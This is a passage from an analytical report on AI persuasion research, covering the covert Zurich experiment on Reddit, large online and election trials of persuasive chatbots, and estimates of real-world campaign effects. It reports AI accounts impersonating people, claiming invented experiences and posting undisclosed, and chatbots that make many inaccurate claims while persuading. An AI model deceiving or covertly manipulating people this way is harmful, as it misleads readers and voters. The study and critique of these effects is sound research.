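Other publicly reported numbers are hard to reconcile. In a Reddit comment, the researchers said their accounts had earned 137 deltas and more than 20,000 upvotes. 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* put the total number of comments at 1,783, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gave the same totals. These figures imply a rate of 7.7% deltas per comment, which is about half the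 rate among the 478 surviving posts and not far above the lower bound.

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, from 33 accounts in five Reddit communities.

Part of the difference may be due to timing, because the researchers wrote their draft while the experiment was still running. Repeated comments on the same post can't explain much of it, since the archive contains almost exactly one comment per thread. Some of the 1,783 comments may have come from the shadow-banned accounts, whose comments no one could have seen or awarded deltas. The delta total, however, is consistent with the number of surviving accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account, and 137 deltas across 13 accounts is about 10.5 each.

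This still leaves hundreds of comments unexplained, and no one seems to have publicly reconciled the counts. Replacing 70 deltas with 137 in the calculation above would be a mistake, because the larger total evidently covers comments outside the draft's analysis.

### What a delta records

A poster can award a delta without changing sides, as the draft's own example shows. A user argues that schools should pay more to teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One commenter objects that unequal pay would breed resentment among colleagues and steer pupils towards whatever the market values. The poster awards a delta and thanks the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored. Another commenter suggests paying all teachers more, and the poster agrees and awards a second delta. The poster doesn't give up the idea of extra pay for hard-to-staff subjects in either reply.

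A delta might correspond to a shift of 3 points or 60 on the 0 to 100 scale that online trials use. Someone who shifts by 10 points might award no delta, because they forgot or didn't want to concede in public. A persuasive rate of 18% therefore can't be converted into a percentage-point effect on opinion.

The experiment also did not record posters' later opinions, so someone who awarded a delta could have returned to their old view within days. It did not measure the effect on people who read a discussion without joining it, although they would often matter more to an influence operation than the poster would.

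Still, a delta has an advantage over the scores in OpenAI's offline test because it comes from the person whose opinion was at stake, who was not paid and could have ignored the comment. The awards are evidence that the AI comments affected some of the people they were aimed at, though they are a poor measure of how much.

### The tactics in the comments

Once the archive was public, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label every comment in it. They found that the writer claimed an identity or referred to someone else's in 67.2% of the comments. The writer claimed a first-person identity, such as lawyer, immigrant or veteran, in 42.9%, and referred to a characteristic of the other side, such as their religion or politics, in 46.1%. Some comments did both.

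The 67.2% overstates the share of comments with a fake persona, because the label for other people's identities was fairly loose. The published examples include mentions of "teenagers" and "American tourists" in discussions about those groups. The 42.9% is closer to what most people would call impersonation, and is already a large share. 64.7% of comments claimed authority from personal experience, which a language model doesn't have, and 74.8% cited outside sources such as laws or research.

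By contrast, in earlier studies of the forum that Jaidka and Ahmed cite, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. People also agreed about as often as they disagreed, whereas 93.3% of the AI comments contained disagreement. Some of this contrast may come from the forum's rules, because the AI comments were direct replies, which must challenge the post, while replies further down a discussion can agree. The human figures also come from other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads is still needed.

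The analysis doesn't show what earned the deltas, because it covers the text of the comments and not their success. If two-thirds of both the successful and unsuccessful comments mentioned an identity, the overall figure would still be 67%, even though the tactic had made no difference. The archive also doesn't record which condition produced each comment, so it can't show whether personalised replies used identity more than generic ones.

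Matching the comments to their deltas would help only partly, because a model might tell personal stories mostly in discussions of personal subjects, where posters could be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons. A convincing test would let the AI invent a persona on a random half of the posts and forbid it on the rest. The result shouldn't be assumed, because in DeepMind's study of manipulation, the model's use of manipulative techniques poorly predicted whether it succeeded.

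### Two percentiles from the same forum

The Zurich team ranked its personalised AI at the 99th percentile of r/ChangeMyView users. OpenAI's offline test, which also drew on r/ChangeMyView, put GPT-4o between the 80th and 90th percentiles, below the company's superhuman threshold at the 95th. The two percentiles measure different things, so the Zurich experiment did not cross OpenAI's threshold, even though GPT-4o wrote some of its replies.

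OpenAI compared single AI replies with single human replies. The Zurich team compared the AI's overall success rate with those of individual users, so its percentile is the share of regular users who earned deltas less often than the AI did. An AI can rank very high on the Zurich measure even if most of its comments fail, as long as users' comments fail more often.

The Zurich rates can be used to show how far apart the two measures are. Pick one personalised AI comment and one human comment at random, and say that a comment wins if it earned a delta and the other did not:

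- The AI comment wins 17.5% of the time (0.18 × 0.973).
- The human comment wins 2.2% of the time (0.82 × 0.027).
- The remaining 80.3% are ties, nearly always because neither comment earned anything.

If ties are split evenly, the AI wins about 58% of the time. The same data therefore put it at the 99th percentile of users and at roughly the 58th percentile of comments. This doesn't mean the Zurich system was worse than the GPT-4o OpenAI tested, because OpenAI's raters gave graded scores for how persuasive a reply looked, which produce far fewer ties than deltas do.

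The Zurich ranking is also less precise than "99th percentile" suggests. The confidence interval for the personalised replies starts at 13%, a rate that would rank between the community-aligned replies, at the 75th percentile of experts, and the generic ones, at the 96th. The draft nonetheless describes the results as approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risks from AI. It cites *Levels of AGI* for this, but that scale sets no danger thresholds.

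### Consent and the aftermath

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers contacted its moderators only in March 2025, after the experiment had finished. The moderators told users in an announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that they would have refused permission. They objected to the profiling of posters and the invented victims, and complained that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so only a test on an unaware audience could show what a malicious actor might achieve. A prompt published in 404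 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* weakened their case, because it falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepted in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that some studies can go ahead without consent if no other method would work and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. But she would have required the moderators' permission and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards.

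In 2024 the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. It later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* also reports an internal investigation, whose findings the university does not appear to have published. The researchers apologised, chose not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. That respects the moderators' wishes, but it also means the team will not release the deletions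 by condition or the rates adjusted for timing, which would settle some of the doubts about its results.

No one seems to have replicated the experiment on the forum with newer models and users' consent. The closest recent experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

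The Zurich accounts hid that they were AI, but they openly tried to change the poster's mind, and the poster had asked people to try. In that respect, the experiment resembles Kalla's open conversation more than the stealth chatbot, and its delta rates are a poor guide to how persuasive the same comments would be in a discussion where nobody had asked for an argument. Kalla's result may also be an imperfect guide to that, since the stealth chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up and may have had few chances to argue.

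## Large online trials of AI persuasion

Online trials measure how far people's opinions move, which the Zurich experiment's count of deltas did not. They use comparison groups and sometimes have tens of thousands of participants. In the largest of them, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot moved opinion on a policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots had much less effect on the choice between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. When researchers followed up with participants months after a different set of policy conversations, most of the effect had gone.

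### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. In each conversation, the researchers had the model argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

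A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model. A fake account that posts comments and never gets a reply would have the smaller effect at best.

The researchers mainly wanted to find out why some chatbots persuade better than others. They compared models of different sizes, measured by the computing power used to train them. They also varied the models' post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant), instructions, and information about the participant.

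| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the replies, on open Llama models | 2.3 |
| The same, on leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

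The reward model was a second AI trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model like the small Llama, so a leading developer's threshold for its own new models would not cover it.

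Among commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4.5. On their overall trend, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points. Training the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on their persuasiveness, which is consistent with the poor performance of the Zurich model trained on delta-winning comments.

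Personalisation, which people seem to worry about most, had the smallest effect. The researchers gave models the participant's opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender, ideology and party as well. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the Zurich team saw little difference on Reddit. A profile may add little in a conversation partly because people tell the chatbot what they think anyway.

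### More claims, more of them false

The best predictor of a chatbot's persuasiveness was the number of checkable claims it made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in participants' views. Two strategies from the psychology of persuasion, appealing to a participant's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, worked less well than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use facts changes more about a conversation than the number of claims, so the claims may not account for the whole difference in persuasiveness.

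Hackenburg and colleagues also had a model with web search check all 466,769 claims, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions, moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

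The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the versions, though, false claims had no visible effect beyond adding to the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Chatbots may make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce 25 in nine minutes.

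False claims don't seem to hurt a persuader much, either. In the later debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). So a chatbot can mislead people without their noticing, even if no one has told it to deceive.

### Voters in three elections

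Opinions about candidates may be harder to shift than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 (strongly for one) to 100 (strongly for the other), talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them, chosen at random, and then rated their preference again.

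None of the election trials had a neutral control group. The table shows the gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots, so if both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half that gap.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, in points | Gap if the chatbots avoided facts | Gap in stated votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
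| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The difference between the US and the other two countries is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the preference gap runs from 2.0 to 3.7 points in the US and from 7.5 to 12.6 in Canada. The obvious explanation is that by autumn 2024 nearly every American had a settled view of Trump, and many had one of Harris. Another trial by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, is consistent with this. Most people had presumably thought much less about that question. Among the 193 participants without strong views, those who talked with the "yes" chatbot ended up 23 points more favourable than those who talked with the "no" chatbot.

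The trials differed in other ways, however. Half of the US conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, and these were less persuasive than the ones about policy. Counting only the policy conversations raises the US gap to about 3.8 points, still far below Canada's. The chatbots and procedures also differed, so familiarity with the candidates is a plausible but untested explanation.

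As in the UK experiments, much of the persuasive effect depended on facts. Forbidding the chatbots to use facts and evidence cut the gap by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots that did not tailor their arguments to the participant. They found no significant loss of persuasiveness, though the trial could have missed a loss of several points.

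The chatbots again made inaccurate claims, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher. The researchers had instructed every chatbot to stick to facts. A right-wing campaign that used such a chatbot in good faith could spread more falsehoods than its opponent.

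### Chatbots against people with a reason to win

To judge whether a chatbot is dangerously persuasive, it helps to know how well a person would do in its place. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human participants who earned more when they succeeded in persuading others. (Other researchers often cite this work as Schoenegger and colleagues, after the first author of an earlier version.) Other participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. The persuader, either human or Claude, tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

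Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. These rates flatter both, since people often pick the right answer without any help. A better measure is how the persuaders changed quiz scores:

| Persuader | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
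| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, almost entirely on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had been confident that Claude was wrong about something, they went along with it less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). There was no such drop for human persuaders. This might be a problem for a chatbot that someone consults every day, but not for a fake account that argues with a stranger only once.

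A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, although it was better at misleading participants. Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones, which gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

Hölbling and colleagues found no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people in their meta-analysis, which includes the Claude experiment. But about 76% of the variation among the 12 results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so some combinations of model, task and format probably favour AI and others favour people. No single factor explained the variation. A statistical model that included all the factors explained 82% of it and suggested that AI does better in conversations than in one-off messages. However, fitting that many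 factors to 12 results is risky, and the same analysis implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

Trials that finished in 2026 gave much clearer results. The debater study used later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared them with several groups of human persuaders. Ordinary survey participants moved opinion 4.7 points further than a neutral chat did. Hackenburg and colleagues also held a tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade strangers, and the best tenth or so moved opinion 7.2 points. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm moved it 6.9 points. The AI moved it about 13 points, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of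 human persuaders.

The two sets of researchers disagree about the reason. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude was persuasive partly because it sounded certain, using words such as "completely" and "totally". In the debater study, the AI used fewer such words than people did and still won. The number of claims explains that result better, and it may also explain the quiz result, since Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders. However, Liu and colleagues' analysis gave more weight to the confident language.

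### From opinions to actions

Most of these trials measured people's stated opinions, but a few from 2026 recorded what people did. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted participants as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Both experiments found an effect on signing, of 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, which used different models and instructions. In the first experiment, participants also gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

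The debater study also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with human canvassers at raising donations. After a conversation with one or the other, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 7p. Canvassers may be less persuasive when typing to strangers, so the result doesn't show whether the AI would outperform canvassers working door to door.

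The effect was even larger in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had people choose a book. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22%, close to chance, in another condition. Few people have strong preferences among unfamiliar books, so there was little resistance to overcome.

All of these actions required little of participants. Giving away part of a bonus that a researcher has just handed you is easier than giving your own money. No trial has checked whether a chatbot changed an actual vote.

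### How long the effects last

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Lin and colleagues reported a similar figure for the US election, about a third after more than a month. They based it on whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still the furthest from their starting point later on. That measures how stable individual changes were, but it is less direct evidence that the chatbots caused the later differences than a comparison of the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up. In that comparison, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

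In the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants from the debater study rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation contest got another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked with the AI no longer gave detectably more.

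A conversation in the last weeks of a campaign could therefore still have some influence on polling day, while one from the previous year would have very little. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### How close the trials come to ordinary life

The issues in these trials were real, as were the petitions and the charity. Lin and colleagues recruited voters who were about to choose between the candidates the chatbots discussed. Participants in the *Levers* experiments stayed much longer than they had to, so at least some people will put up with a long political argument from a chatbot.

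The participants, though, had joined paid surveys and passed a writing test before the conversation started, so they were probably more willing than the average voter to read several hundred words about tax policy. The trials provide little evidence about people who would leave the conversation instead.

Participants also knew they were in a study, and some may have reported a change of mind because they thought the researchers wanted one. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a fair argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it gives less reason to rule out politeness for the other 11 points.

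The published procedure for the US election trial suggests that participants did not know the AI would try to persuade them, although Nature Asia reported that participants in the election trials did. Lin and colleagues told the US participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only at the end. The US result is therefore closer to what a covert campaign might achieve than to what an openly partisan chatbot would.

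Perhaps the biggest difference from a real campaign is that participants heard only one side. A Canadian who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot did not then talk with the pro-Poilievre one, watch a Conservative advertisement, or hear the opposing case from a relative. The 10-point gap in Canada therefore measures how far apart two groups end up when each hears one case, not where a voter would settle after hearing both.

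Finally, the election trials relied on what people said they would do if the vote were held that day. Ballots are secret, so researchers can't check how they voted. Most of these differences suggest that effects would be smaller outside a trial. Repeated use may be an exception, since a person may return to the same chatbot for months and come to trust it.

### Why the results do not fit on one scale

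We can't tell which AI was more persuasive by comparing the 10 points from Canada with the 18% delta rate from Zurich, as a small example shows.

Suppose ten people are about to vote on the drinks tax. Their support for it, from 0 to 100, is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 48 and 49, and anyone above 50 will vote yes. All ten have explained their views on a forum where they can award deltas, and an AI replies to each of them. Here are three things that might happen:

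| Result of the replies | Average shift in opinion | Change in "yes" votes | Delta rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 4 points, and nobody thinks that is worth a delta | 4 points | 20 percentage points | 0% |
| The firmest opponent moves from 5 to 45 and awards a delta, and nobody else moves | 4 points | 0 | 10% |
| Nobody's support changes, but two people award deltas for a point they had not considered | 0 | 0 | 20% |

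The first AI wins the most votes, the third wins the most deltas, and the first two tie on opinion. One measure can't be calculated from another, because the number of votes depends on how many people start near 50 and the number of deltas depends on what people choose to reward.

The election trials show the same pattern on a larger scale. In the US, a 2.9-point gap in preference went with a gap of 3.1 percentage points in votes for Harris. In Poland, a 9.9-point gap in preference went with vote gaps of 9.5 percentage points for one candidate and 6.3 for the other.

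Different comparison groups make matters worse, as they did with the debater and DeepMind studies.

Meta-analyses convert effects to a common unit by dividing each one by the spread of answers in its study. Hölbling and colleagues did this for quiz answers, support for policies and ratings of how effective a message seemed. These outcomes still measure different things, since people can rate a message as effective without changing their minds. Comparisons are safest within a single trial, where the outcome and the comparison group stay fixed. Ranking the Zurich accounts against the chatbots in Canada would require testing both in the same way.

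## From an effect in a trial to an effect on a population

Participants in online trials are paid and usually hear only one side. Outside a trial, a persuader has to find an audience and hold its attention while opponents do the same.

### Multiplying out the steps

A rough estimate of total influence multiplies four quantities:

people persuaded = people reached × share who pay attention × effect per attentive exposure × share of the effect that lasts

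Whatever opposing messages undo then comes off the total.

Suppose the AI-written comment on the drinks tax spreads across a city that is about to vote on the tax. All the inputs here are illustrative:

1. The comment gets 150,000 views, each from a different person.
2. 10% of those people read it, which makes 15,000 readers.
3. Reading it raises support for the tax by 2 percentage points, so the tax gains 300 supporters.
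4. 40% of the effect lasts until the vote, which leaves 120 people.

The number that matters to the vote is 120, although anyone reporting on this comment would probably lead with the 150,000 views. Even 120 is an overestimate, because some people would see the comment twice.

Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the result, but some inputs vary more than others in practice. The next table shows the result when one input changes and the others stay the same.

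| Input | Low value | People persuaded | High value | People persuaded | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,500 | 1 | 15 million | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who pay attention | 1% | 12 | 50% | 600 | 50 |
| Effect, in percentage points | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 600 | 20 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 15% | 45 | 60% | 180 | 4 |

These ranges are also guesses, but there is evidence that reach varies most. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this its central claim, and the petition experiments are consistent with it. Of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the best raised signing by 23.7 percentage points and the worst by 16.2, so switching from the worst to the best would increase a campaign's effect by less than half. The researchers suggested that the main bottleneck may be getting people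 to engage at all.

Opposing comments can reduce the effect by an amount that is hard to estimate. If an equally good comment against the tax reaches the same readers, the net change could be close to zero. The AI may also replace other persuasion. If the 15,000 readers would otherwise have read a human-written comment that raised support by 1.5 points, the AI adds only 0.5 points, or 30 people instead of 120. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that nobody yet knows how often this happens.

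### The price of a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues tried to quantify the steps between an effect in a trial and an effect on a population. They used the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most research on AI persuasion measures acceptance. Chen and colleagues measured that too, and also estimated how much it costs to get people to receive the message.

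Two experiments on Prolific, with more than 10,000 participants, measured acceptance. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. The chat and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot did no better than the adverts.

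To estimate the cost of reception, the researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with the chatbot. They also tried offering people $1 for a conversation and worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific. For comparison, they used YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip, which they priced at $50 per thousand views on the advice of campaign professionals.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Lasting effect assumed, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
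|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video advert almost entirely because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advert would keep only 1% of its effect outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median estimate, the advert's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per person persuaded. The advert is cheaper than every version of the chatbot as long as it keeps more than about 2% of its effect.

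Some difference in treatment is fair, since someone who types a reply to a chatbot is paying attention. But the researchers acknowledged that the chatbot's effect might shrink too. When they compared transcripts, people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta.

The estimates of scale are more robust. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with a $1 offer, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, if 150,000 people saw the advert, about 1,330 would have a conversation, and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points would persuade 66 of them. The comment on the drinks tax persuaded 120 people despite a much weaker effect, because reading it takes so little effort. The conversational format makes AI very persuasive in trials, but it also deters most of the potential audience.

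A political campaign has since had a similar response rate, about 1%, at a much larger scale. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group allied with the Democrats hired the firm Convos to text voters and let an AI answer anyone who wrote back. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, the campaign messaged more than 1 million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. If each conversation had the 5-point lasting effect, the campaign gained about 500 votes. The group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin, but KSL mentions no control group, so the result doesn't show whether the texts helped.

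### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Even a message that reaches people and holds their attention may not change their vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. The earlier experiments covered mail, phone calls, canvassing and some advertising. The best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in a general election was zero. For contact in the last two months before the election, the evidence suggested that about 1 in 800 voters was persuaded, or 1 in 175 at the most optimistic.

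Their own experiments tested door-to-door canvassing, which should have had a good chance of working. A canvassing organisation surveyed voters, then sent canvassers to their homes with either a persuasive script or an unrelated placebo script. The scripts were identical until the right person had come to the door. The organisation then surveyed everyone it had reached in both groups. Voters who had talked politics on the doorstep had certainly received the message, so lack of attention can't explain the zero effect.

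Opposing messages that cancel each other out cannot explain this either. An opponent did not know which voters had been treated, so it could not target its reply at them alone, and whatever it sent reached both groups.

Kalla and Broockman attributed the result to party labels and timing. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard most of what they care to know, and they can infer most of the rest from the candidate's party. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't distinguish the options. They also persuaded people many months before a general election, but in the studies that followed up with those voters, the effect faded before election day.

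The online trials partly fit this account. Chatbots moved Americans much less on Trump and Harris than on a ballot question about psychedelic drugs. The Canadian and Polish trials fit less well, since chatbots moved preferences by large amounts in general elections with familiar parties. Either an AI conversation is a stronger treatment than a canvasser's visit, or people in a paid survey are easier to move than people at their front doors. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations.

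A common objection to field experiments like Kalla and Broockman's is that they test very small doses. One visit or leaflet on top of a year of politics may have no measurable effect, while a whole campaign might have a large one. Kalla and Broockman found that most voters in their studies had no other persuasive visit, which weakens the idea that the visit made no difference because voters had already had so many. This doesn't settle what a whole campaign can do, and they made no claim about the effects of a candidate's positions or press coverage. They also had less evidence on television and online advertising than on personal contact, which is a limitation here because people are likely to see AI-made material on a screen.

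Hewitt and colleagues analysed 617 adverts that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences in how well the adverts persuaded, and common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which would do best. A campaign that tests many adverts and spends its money on the best ones could therefore persuade more people than the average effect suggests. AI makes it cheap to produce adverts to test. But the tests measured what survey respondents thought after seeing an advert, so they don't show that the best adverts would have changed votes in an election.

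An effect found in a survey experiment can shrink drastically in the field. According to AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, survey experiments had found that messages about election security greatly increased trust in elections. Thad Kousser and colleagues then analysed a field experiment with similar messages among conservative voters in Texas in 2024, and found no increase in turnout or in general confidence in elections. People wrote those messages, but there is no obvious reason why the effects of AI-written ones would not shrink too.

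### Why there are so few field trials of AI messages

The obvious remedy is to test AI messages in the same way, with people's consent and an outcome such as voting or donating. Few such trials seem to exist. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come close, but they used paid participants. Kalla's eight-week study of a stealth chatbot measured only attitudes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) compared AI with human campaigners in the US and UK by asking people to imagine that one had contacted them, which can show how people feel about such contact but not whether they would answer it.

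Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose researchers split people into two equal groups, and about half of the people in each would support the candidate anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 95% standard, they need about 3.92 / *d*² people in each group. Small effects therefore require enormous experiments:

| What the trial compares | Assumed effect, in percentage points | People needed in each group |
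|---|---|---|
| Contacted and uncontacted voters, at 1 persuaded in 800 | 0.125 | 2.5 million |
| The same, at 1 persuaded in 175 | 0.57 | 120,000 |
| Texted and untexted voters, if 1% reply and replying has a 5-point effect | 0.05 | 15.7 million |
| Persuasive and neutral conversations, among people who reply | 5 | 1,600 |

The trial in the third row would need more people than live in Wisconsin. The trial in the fourth row is easy by comparison, and it uses the same method as the canvassers with two scripts. The AI would start every conversation in the same way, then either argue for the candidate or stick to neutral information such as polling hours. With more than 10,000 conversations, the Wisconsin campaign could have run this trial even if only a third of the people had answered a survey afterwards. It would have had to give up half of its persuasive conversations, which may be why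 campaigns rarely volunteer.

Turnout is easier to study than vote choice because American states record who voted. Northeastern University (2026) describes a national experiment on whether text messages increased turnout in the 2018 midterms. Researchers could repeat the experiment with AI-written texts, although the new study would measure mobilisation rather than changes of mind.

Another possibility is to use open social networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services. Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose this as a way around the big platforms' control of feeds and data. Researchers have already used such tools to test alternative feeds during major political events, and to reduce emotional manipulation by changing the app people use to read posts.

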